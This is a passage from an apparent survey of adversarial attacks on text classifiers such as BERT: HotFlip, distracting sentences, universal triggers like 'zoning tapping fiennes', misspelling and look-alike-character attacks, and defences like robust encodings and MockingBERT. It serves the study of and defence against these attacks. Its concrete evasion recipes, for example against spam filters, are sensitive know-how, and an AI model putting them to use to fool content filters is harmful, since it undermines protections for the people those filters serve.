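Some shortcuts involve both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the premise usually implies the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS from cases where this rule holds and cases where it fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

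HANS covers the general overlap rule and two narrower versions. Under the subsequence rule, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, but "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced". Under the constituent rule, a premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd.

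They also counted how often MNLI's training pairs support or contradict each rule, then fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS. In the table, the counts for the overlap rule include the counts for the narrower rules.

| Rule | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it | BERT's accuracy where the rule holds | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
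| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on MNLI. It averaged about 55% over the six parts of HANS, where answering "implies" every time would give 50%. It got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

Crowd workers averaged only 76% on a sample of the sentences, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers do not seem to have relied on overlap, since they got 75% right where the overlap rule holds and 77% where it fails. BERT had the necessary grammar, as earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute BERT's errors mostly to MNLI, which has only 261 pairs that contradict the rule. A model could account for 133 of those with another shortcut,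 by treating a negation found only in the premise as a sign of contradiction.

### Features that predict well but change easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of classifiers' vulnerability to attack arises because they rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that an attacker can easily change.

Their definition starts with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any rule that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

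$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted version of every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{x'\in S(x)}y\,f(x')\Big]>0$$

Let f be +1 when a review names the popular actor and −1 when it does not, and suppose half the reviews name him. If f matches the label (+1 for positive, −1 for negative) in 70% of reviews, the average of f times the label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the feature is useful. An attacker who can add or delete the name can make f disagree with the label in every review, which lowers the average to −1. Ordinary training depends only on the average without an attack, so it does not favor features that would survive one.

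Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on photographs. In one experiment, they picked a new class at random for each training image, changed the pixels very slightly until an existing classifier assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these seemingly mislabelled images still classified unaltered test images well. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in normal photographs.

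Other researchers dispute how much this explains. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that use no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as a separate category, blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful in the way natural image features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these patterns are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers, and so are not accidents of the dataset.

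All of this evidence comes from images, where a pixel can change by an amount too small to notice. Text does not allow changes that small, but its words can be counted, which makes the theory easier to test. If an attack works by adding the word "nobody", a researcher can count how often "nobody" occurs with each label in the training data. The attacks that provide this kind of evidence begin with a fast way of finding damaging words.

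### HotFlip's estimate

A review of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 single-token replacements, and running the classifier on each would be slow. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) showed how to estimate the effect of all of them from one run of the model and one gradient calculation. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. This is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's weights.

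Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the estimate for single characters. For tokens with embeddings, replacing token a with token b changes the loss L by about

$$\Delta L\approx(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a}L$$

Here e stands for an embedding, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the review "A good film" has a loss of 0.13 with the correct label "positive". Suppose also that the embedding of "good" is (0.8, 0.1) and the gradient at its position is (−0.4, 0.2). The loss then rises if the first number in the embedding falls or the second rises.

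| Replacement for "good" | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−1.2, 0.5) | +0.58 |
| decent | (0.5, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.2) | +0.16 |
| fine | (0.6, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.1) | +0.10 |
| great | (0.9, 0.0) | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.06 |

With two classes, the label reverses when the loss exceeds 0.69, the loss at a probability of one half. According to the estimate, only "bad" among the listed words would reverse the label, raising the loss to 0.71. The estimate is exact only for tiny changes, and replacing a word is a large change, so an attacker would use the estimate to shortlist words and then run the model on the best candidates.

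Changing a word to "bad" also makes the review itself negative, so the classifier would be right to change its answer. To prevent this, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these rules, one or two replacements fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. An attacker who adds text has more freedom, since every original word stays in place.

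### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a piece of text from the passage. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

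A program drafted these sentences by changing names, numbers and some other words in the question, inventing an answer of the same type as the correct one, and using about 50 hand-written rules to combine the altered question and invented answer into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and three other workers removed any sentence that contradicted the correct answer. The attack then tested up to five approved sentences on the model and kept the most damaging one.

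Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures how many words the system's answer shares with the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The average still fell to 46.6 when Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, without querying the model, so most of the drop did not require a search. People's scores fell much less, from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence and to 79.5 with the worst of up to five. The larger drop is partly because five attempts give people more chances to make an unrelated mistake.

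In a second attack, Jia and Liang searched for any ten words that lowered the score, whether or not they formed a sentence. The average score of the four systems they tried fell from 75.7 to 6.7. The added words were usually gibberish containing many terms from the question.

Attacks on images exploit a model's excessive sensitivity to changes that do not matter. Jia and Liang describe the opposite weakness, which they call overstability. The systems they tested treated a sentence about the wrong person in the wrong game as though it answered the question. BERT showed a similar weakness on HANS, usually giving the same answer whether the doctor had paid the actor or the actor had paid the doctor. A model can have both weaknesses, and a test that only rewords texts without changing their meaning will miss overstability.

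### One trigger for many inputs

A distracting sentence has to be written for a particular question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that cause errors on almost any input. Using such a string, called a universal trigger, requires no further access to the model, so whoever finds one can pass it on to people who know nothing about the classifier. Some triggers also work on models other than the one used to find them.

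The search extends HotFlip. To make positive reviews look negative, Wallace and colleagues put "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews and computed the gradient of the loss for the label "negative", averaged over the batch. For each position, they used HotFlip's formula to list the 20 words predicted to lower that loss the most, tested them on the batch and kept the best. They repeated this on new batches until the words stopped changing. They used a word list to exclude words with an obvious sentiment, such as "amazing".

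The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes" for positive SST-2 sentences. Adding these words to the front of each sentence reduced the accuracy of a recurrent network with fixed word embeddings from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative sentences, "comedy comedy blutarsky" reduced it from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single word lowered accuracy on positive sentences to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. For a classifier built on ELMo, four meaningless characters lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 89.1% to 51.5%.

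Adding the word "nobody" to the front of SNLI hypotheses reduced one model's accuracy on true implications from 89.5% to 0.03%. "Nobody" can change what a sentence means, and with it the correct label, but "championship" is much less likely to do so and still reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.83%.

Wallace and colleagues then checked whether the triggers matched annotation artefacts. They ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by pointwise mutual information,

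$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

which is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would produce. For contradiction, "nobody" ranked first of all words, and the other nine triggers they list were in the top 3%. The match also worked in reverse. "No", "tv" and "naked", chosen only for their high PMI with contradiction, reduced a model's accuracy on implications to between 1.5% and 3.8%. The exceptions were mostly among triggers for "implies", where "conspicuous" ranked only at the 22nd percentile. These triggers were also largely unsuccessful. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict implication mainly from word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap between sentences it was not written for.

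The SNLI results are good evidence for the view of Ilyas and colleagues, because "nobody" is a useful feature by their definition and anyone can add it. The evidence from SQuAD is weaker. A trigger made BiDAF answer "new york" to 42.9% of "where" questions, compared with 16.9% when Wallace and colleagues added "new york" alone. When they built triggers from words that often occur next to answers to such questions, the best reached only 19.9%, so simple word associations explain little of that attack's success. Wallace and colleagues did not run the analysis on the sentiment triggers, so it is not known whether "zoning" was a cue in SST-2.

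Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, offer a different explanation. They changed words in individual texts and found that the changed texts fooled mainly classifiers whose embeddings had the same number of dimensions as those of the model under attack. An attack that exploited cues in the data should work on any model trained on those data. But these changes were fitted to one model and one text, whereas a universal trigger must work across a whole dataset, which favours cues in that dataset. The two findings may therefore concern different attacks.

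### Triggers that sound natural

A filter could easily reject the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" as nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reported effective triggers that looked natural to people. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) pursued the same aim in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* by adding two conditions to the earlier search. Triggers had to follow a common part-of-speech pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and the search penalised those with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model (here, GPT-2).

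For negative film reviews, the search found the phrase "fearlessly captivating vulnerability", which cut accuracy from 89.3% to 12.1%. For positive reviews, it found "irredeemably disgusting garbage", with reported accuracy as low as 4%.

These phrases are more fluent, but they also express an opinion. A reader who finds "irredeemably disgusting garbage" at the start of a favourable review could reasonably call the whole text mixed or negative. The classifier's new answer may then be defensible, and the text would not be an adversarial example in the usual sense. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words to avoid this. In the 2026 experiments, adding "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 37.8%, so much of the effect can be explained without any subtle weakness in the classifier. The experiments do show that requiring fluency need not make an attack much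 weaker when sentiment words are allowed.

### Repairing the training data

If triggers exploit accidents in a dataset, a better dataset might remove the problem. The strongest support comes from McCoy and colleagues, who added 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to MNLI's 392,702 training pairs and fine-tuned BERT again. Its accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, including the parts where it had scored 4% and 16%, and its MNLI score did not drop. BERT could evidently learn the distinctions once the training data required them.

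BERT learned less when the added training pairs differed from the test pairs. In one run, McCoy and colleagues left out the passive sentences whose answer is "implies" but kept the other passive sentences. BERT then got 0% of the omitted kind right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. Word overlap is also misleading in a separate set of comparisons, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On these, the added training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

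Removing the easy examples can fail, according to Gururangan and colleagues. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain in the other two classes and become a cue for them. Deletion also discards examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing each cue across the labels instead. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a similar problem with distracting sentences. If these always come last in the training paragraphs, a model can learn to ignore the last sentence, so the researchers varied where the distracting sentences appeared and which false answers they contained.

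Another approach is to have people write examples that a current model gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents an entailment dataset collected this way in three rounds. A RoBERTa model trained on these data with the premises removed scored 51.0% on the first round's test set, 42.6% on the second and 41.5% on the third. These scores are well below the 67% that a much simpler classifier reached on SNLI, but above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. With the premises restored, the model scored only 43.3% and 43.0% on the last two rounds, so although the cues were weaker in the new data, the model had not learned to solve the harder pairs.

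Whether retraining fixes an error also depends on the type of error. Arockiaraj and colleagues describe an experiment by Nelson Liu, Schwartz and Smith in which a little training on difficult examples largely fixed errors caused by word overlap and negation but hardly affected those caused by misspellings. In their own retraining, Arockiaraj and colleagues spent 100 rounds searching for new triggers and training the classifier on reviews that contained them, which raised its accuracy on attacked negative reviews from 3.0% to 48.8%. They conclude that the fault lay in the dataset, but the classifier still got more than half of the attacked negative reviews wrong.

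Ilyas and colleagues changed the data most extensively, rebuilding a set of training images to contain mainly the features used by a network already hardened against attack. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the data alone can make a large difference to robustness. But the method requires a robust model to begin with.

Some cues should also stay in the data. "Captivating" usually signals praise, and balancing such words across the labels would make a sentiment classifier less accurate by removing evidence it needs. But leaving them in means a reviewer can mislead the classifier by surrounding a complaint with praise for another film.

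## Changed characters and the tokenizer

An attacker can also keep every word of a text and change a few letters. Spammers have long misspelt words to get past filters while keeping the message readable. Pre-trained models cope with rare words better than older classifiers did, but the way they split text into tokens gives an attacker more options.

### How a misspelling changes the tokens

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, including whole words, word fragments and single characters. Jezabek and Singh (2022) note in *MockingBERT* that building rare words from fragments lets the model avoid the "unknown" token that older models used for any word outside their vocabulary.

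The tokenizer first splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks. For each word, it looks for the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, cuts that piece off and repeats the search on the rest. If the whole word is in the vocabulary, the first search finds it.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) describe a sentiment classifier that labelled the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive, but labelled it negative when they swapped two letters to make "beuatiful". If "beautiful" is in the tokenizer's vocabulary and the longest matches for the misspelling are "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", the swap turns one familiar token into four unrelated ones.

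Pre-training has shaped the embedding of "beautiful" through many sentences in which people praised something. The embeddings of the four pieces come from their use in other words, and "be" is also a common verb. The layers above could still recover the intended word, but only if the training text contained enough similar misspellings. Jezabek and Singh point out that each word can be misspelt in very many ways, so few of these misspellings will appear often in the training text.

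### One chosen character

Pruthi and colleagues allowed the attacker to swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with an adjacent one on the keyboard. The first and last letters of each word had to stay in place, because earlier studies had found that people can read words with jumbled middles if the ends are intact. The attacker could not change words of fewer than four letters or very common words such as "the".

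The one-character attack tried every permitted edit until the label changed. The two-character attack kept the single edit that lowered the classifier's confidence the most, then tried every edit on the remaining words. This skips most pairs of edits, so the two-character results may understate the damage a full search would do.

They fine-tuned BERT on sentences from film reviews and compared it with three smaller recurrent networks, which read the text as words, characters or both. The attacker could use all four kinds of edit.

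| Classifier | Clean accuracy | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters only | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT (word pieces) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Editing one character overturned about half of BERT's correct predictions and about a quarter of the word-only network's. The word-only network was 11 points less accurate than BERT on unaltered sentences but 13 points more accurate after one edit, so anyone choosing between them by their accuracy on unaltered sentences would have picked the more fragile classifier.

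The explanation is the number of different inputs the attacker can produce. Adding one letter inside "beautiful" gives about 200 different strings. A word-only network treats nearly all of them as the same unknown word, so the attacker can do little more than delete "beautiful" from the review. BERT and the character network receive a different input for almost every string, so the attacker has about 200 chances to find one that pushes the score the wrong way. Results for individual kinds of edit are consistent with this explanation. Swapping letters, which offers few options, reduced BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, while adding letters reduced it to 46.2%.

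The edits rarely changed what the reviews meant to people. In a check of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier, 48 kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

### Recognising the words first

Continuing BERT's training on successful attacks raised its accuracy under the one-character attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%. Pruthi and colleagues had more success with a separate word recogniser, a network that processes the text before it reaches the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, then uses the surrounding words to predict the correct spelling. They trained it on film reviews whose words they had deliberately corrupted.

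The recogniser's vocabulary contained only the 10,000 most frequent words, so it needed a rule for the rest. Pruthi and colleagues tried leaving an unrecognised word unchanged, passing it to a second recogniser with a 78,000-word vocabulary, and replacing it with the neutral word "a". They also tested After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector. The word error rate in the table is the share of words each system got wrong when nearly every longer word contained a misspelling.

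| Protection for BERT | Word error rate | Clean accuracy | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, "a" for unknown words | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

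The system with the second recogniser was the best at recognising words, and made far fewer mistakes than the one with the neutral word. But BERT's accuracy under attack was two points lower with it after one edit. The gap is small, but all three recurrent networks were also less accurate with the second recogniser.

Pruthi and colleagues explain the result with a quantity they call sensitivity. They took a sentence s, chose one word at random, and produced all n permitted misspellings of it. They ran each version through the recogniser and counted how many different inputs the classifier would receive:

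$$\text{sensitivity}=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct inputs to the classifier}}{n}\right]$$

If 200 misspellings of "beautiful" lead to three different outputs, the sensitivity for that word is 1.5%. For a classifier such as BERT, average sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words through, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. A wrong guess does limited harm if the attacker has few wrong guesses to choose from. With the neutral word, every misspelling that the recogniser cannot identify becomes "a", so the attacker can remove a word's meaning but cannot replace the word with a more useful one.

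Swapping letters inside a word does not change the recogniser's input. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful", for example, have the same first and last letters and the same letters in between. With the neutral word, BERT's accuracy under swap attacks was 88.3%, the same as its accuracy on clean text.

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowers accuracy when those words matter. On 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, the paraphrase task, it reduced clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser also replaced correctly spelt names. Passing unknown words through unchanged kept clean accuracy at 89.0%. After two edits, accuracy was 81.5% with this method, 82.5% with the neutral word and 31.0% with BERT alone.

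### Characters that look alike or cannot be seen

Readers can see a misspelling, but they cannot see some other changes to a text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, has different numbers for some characters that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". It also includes characters that take up no visible space. A tokenizer works with the numbers, so two words that look identical on a screen can produce entirely different tokens.

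*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that look-alike characters substantially reduced neural models' performance on several tasks but affected people only mildly or not at all. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied changes that a reader cannot see and found that three such changes were enough to break most of the models they tested. They recommend cleaning the input before a model processes it.

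*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both invisible and look-alike characters survived transmission over SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. If phones or networks had removed the invisible characters on the way, the change would have been harmless in practice.

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, compared ten kinds of change to text, including look-alike characters. They applied each kind at random to about 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in a text and tested RoBERTa on three tasks. The table shows results for six of the changes and two of the tasks. For toxic comments, the score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

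| Change | SNLI accuracy, 20% of words | SNLI accuracy, 50% | SNLI accuracy, 80% | Toxic comments, AUC at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0.93 |
| Spelling by sound | 87.4% | 84.8% | 82.8% | 0.92 |
| Words run together | 86.1% | 77.5% | 69.1% | 0.92 |
| Misspellings people had made | 78.4% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 0.91 |
| Keyboard slips | 76.9% | 60.2% | 44.2% | 0.88 |
| Symbols inserted in words | 76.0% | 52.3% | 34.7% | 0.85 |
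| Look-alike characters | 53.1% | 35.3% | 34.4% | 0.64 |

Look-alike characters did by far the most damage at the lowest level, where four words in five were unchanged. At 50%, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI, which has three labels, was close to chance. Eger and Benz attribute part of the effect to the tokenizer, which splits the text at unfamiliar characters, producing many more tokens. A long comment may then exceed the model's maximum length and lose its ending. SNLI's sentences are short, so the loss of familiar tokens is a more likely explanation there.

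The changes differ in strength at the same percentage, since some alter one letter per word and others alter most of the letters. Spelling by sound looks mild partly because the program left many words unchanged. Some of the look-alikes were not close matches. Eger and Benz's example turns "harmless" into "häruplēs", so at the heaviest setting some readers would struggle too. The results at 20% are therefore the most informative. They are averages over random changes, so an attacker who tested changes on the model could expect to do better.

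### One code for similar spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) went further in limiting how many distinct outputs an attacker can produce. The attacker could make one typo in every word, again keeping the first and last letters. This gives the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions, and the average SST-2 sentence about 10⁹⁷. An attack that searched only some of these versions cut BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 93.8% to 8.7%. When Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser processed the input first, BERT scored 89.6% on clean sentences and 53.2% under attack.

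Jones and colleagues replaced each word with a code shared by similarly spelled words. They began with 100,000 frequent English words and linked any two that a single typo could turn into the same string. "At" and "aunt", for example, can both become "aut". Giving all linked words one code makes typos nearly harmless, but chains of links then give the same code to words such as "at" and "about", which the classifier may need to tell apart. A second version therefore splits some groups, which keeps more words distinct but leaves the classifier a little more exposed to typos.

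A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most frequent one. The code itself is the group's most frequent word, so BERT still receives ordinary English. If α turns a text into codes and g is the fine-tuned classifier, the whole system computes

$$f(x)=g(\alpha(x))$$

The classifier depends only on α(x), so a researcher needs to check only the different code sequences that typos can produce. For 66% of SST-2 sentences, the second version maps every permitted typo to a single sequence, so one run of BERT determines the prediction for all of them. Jones and colleagues could therefore compute accuracy under the worst permitted typos almost exactly, instead of relying on a search that might miss some typos.

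On SST-2, worst-case accuracy was 80.7% and clean accuracy was 83.1%. Averaged over six GLUE tasks, worst-case accuracy was 71.3% and clean accuracy was 76.1%, ten points below ordinary BERT's 86.2%. Clean accuracy fell further on MNLI, from 84.6% to 69.1%. Merging words probably does more harm there than in judging the tone of a review, because deciding whether one sentence implies another often depends on exact words.

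### Replacing the tokenizer

Jezabek and Singh wanted to avoid this loss on clean text. Their system, MockingBERT, replaces the fine-tuned classifier's tokenizer and first layer of embeddings with a network that reads characters, and leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged. For each character, the network predicts whether a word piece ends there and, if so, what embedding BERT would have used for that piece. They trained the network on 64,000 sentences from books. They corrupted the sentences but kept the embeddings of the correct spellings as the targets, so that "beuatiful" should produce roughly the same embedding as "beautiful".

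They compared MockingBERT with robust encodings on 500 texts per dataset. Their attack changed up to ten words, starting with those most strongly associated with the predicted label, and tried up to four edits on each. One version could also add or remove spaces, as in "defini tely".

| Dataset and protection for BERT | Clean accuracy | Letters changed | Letters and spaces changed |
|---|---|---|---|
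| IMDB, none | 88.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| IMDB, robust encodings | 78.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% |
| IMDB, MockingBERT | 86.8% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| SST-2, none | 91.4% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| SST-2, robust encodings | 75.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% |
| SST-2, MockingBERT | 86.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |

Robust encodings did much better on SST-2 when the attacker could change only letters. When the attacker could also add spaces, the encodings left BERT less accurate than it was with no protection. Jones and colleagues' calculation covers typos inside words, but neither half of a split word need resemble the original. MockingBERT lost little accuracy when spaces were added to the attack, and it lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points on IMDB and 5.2 on SST-2.

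MockingBERT's accuracy figures are less certain than the exact figures for robust encodings because they depend on a short random search. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, its accuracy under attack was 88.6% with letter changes and 89.8% when spaces were allowed as well. A thorough search with more options could not have left accuracy higher, so this one must have missed some successful edits. When Jezabek and Singh raised the limit from 10 changed words per IMDB review to 40, unprotected BERT's accuracy fell to 26.6%. They did not report MockingBERT's accuracy at that setting.

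MockingBERT's improvement required both the character-reading network and training on corrupted text. Without the corrupted training text, MockingBERT scored 56.4% on IMDB under letter changes, below unprotected BERT. Fine-tuning ordinary BERT on similarly corrupted reviews did not help either, giving 53.6%.

### Cleaning posts with rules

Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, 2022) started from changes they had seen in Facebook posts. Their classifier was built to detect engagement bait, posts that ask for likes, comments or shares. Spelling correction is difficult here because so many words have similar spellings. They count 26 dictionary words within one character of "like". A typing error can turn "like" into "lime", which a program that checks only for non-words would accept.

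Bhalerao and colleagues' pipeline begins with two rules. One removes a character or space repeatedly inserted between letters, and the other converts look-alike characters to ordinary letters. The pipeline then gives each word an embedding based on how closely its spelling resembles those of words on a selected list, so a small change in spelling moves the embedding only slightly. They compared these embeddings with BERT and with fastText, which here builds a word's embedding from short runs of its characters. They altered almost every word of the test posts, choosing at random among ten kinds of change.

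| Classifier | AUC, original posts | AUC, altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with both rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| Spelling-based embeddings with both rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| fastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| fastText with both rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |

The spelling-based embeddings' score fell least when the posts were altered, but fastText with the rules scored higher on both the original and altered posts. Most of the practical gain came from the rules, which raised fastText's score on altered posts by 0.116 without lowering its score on the originals. This is encouraging for anyone running a filter, since such rules need few resources and no retraining. But the rules were written for five of the ten kinds of change in the test, and nobody chose the changes by trying them on the classifier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the filter would handle an attacker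 who looks for a new trick.

### Current models and the limits of correction

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, argue that correcting the spelling of every text would not solve the problem. Some words have more than one correct spelling, such as "labor" and "labour". Unusual spellings can also carry information, as when a reviewer stretches out "wow" for emphasis or writes in dialect. The survey finds that research on misspellings declined as large language models spread, and that few new methods for resisting misspellings appeared. Sperduti and Moreo suspect this is due to the cost of experimenting on such models.

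A small test shows how much the result depends on the attacker. For *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to recognise spam in text messages. It labelled 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then applied a fixed series of changes to a few spam messages: character substitutions, extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase. The filter still caught every message it had caught before the changes.

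This does not contradict the losses Pruthi and colleagues measured, because Hummel and colleagues did not search for changes that would fool the filter. They showed only a few messages and gave no accuracy figure for altered texts.

One spam message showed the opposite effect. The filter missed the original, giving it a spam probability near 0, but the substituted characters raised that probability to nearly 1. When Hummel and colleagues normalised the text before classifying it, the probability stayed near 0 and the filter missed the message again. Odd spelling can itself be a sign of spam, and normalising the text removes that sign.

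## Word substitutions found by search

A spelling checker can catch "beuatiful", but it can't detect an attacker replacing "superb" with "wondrous", since both are spelled correctly. Replacing whole words therefore gets around most defences against misspellings. It also makes the damage harder to measure because, while readers can usually recover the word behind a typo, a new word may change a review's meaning and thus its correct label.

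### The parts of an attack

TextAttack, the library used for the character-level attack on 200 film reviews, builds every attack from four parts: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). The goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, for example whether the label is now wrong. The transformation proposes altered texts, such as all versions with one word swapped for a near-synonym. The constraints reject proposals that break a rule, such as one requiring a new word to have the same part of speech as the old one. The search method determines which proposals to test on the classifier and which to build on.

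The transformation and the constraints together determine S(x), the set of versions of x the attacker may use. The search method affects only how thoroughly the attack explores that set. A new attack can therefore succeed more often either by searching better or by allowing a larger set, and readers cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

Morris and colleagues split 16 published attacks into these parts and found that many share components. TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, for example, all rank the words of a text by importance and replace them one at a time. They differ mainly in where they get the replacements and which ones they reject.

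### TextFooler on a short review

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its label. For example, a classifier might give the label "positive" a probability of 0.96 for the review "A gripping story with superb acting". The numbers in this example are invented.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls:

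$$I_w = p_{\text{positive}}(x) - p_{\text{positive}}(x \text{ without } w)$$

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| gripping | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| acting | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| story | 0.95 | 0.01 |

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the wrong label's probability to that word's score, which moves the word further up the list. It does not replace very common words such as "a" and "with", because doing so would make the sentence ungrammatical.

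It then looks for replacements for "superb", the most important word. The candidates are up to 50 words with similar embeddings. Ordinary embeddings would be a poor source, since "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and so end up close together. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. It measures closeness by cosine similarity,

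$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

After finding candidate replacements for a word, TextFooler drops those with a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one embedding. If the minimum similarity is 0.88, for example, TextFooler rejects any candidate that scores lower.

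| Replacement for "superb" | Same part of speech | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | yes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| splendid | yes | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| wondrous | yes | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| sumptuous | yes | 0.84 | rejected |
| superbly | no | – | rejected |

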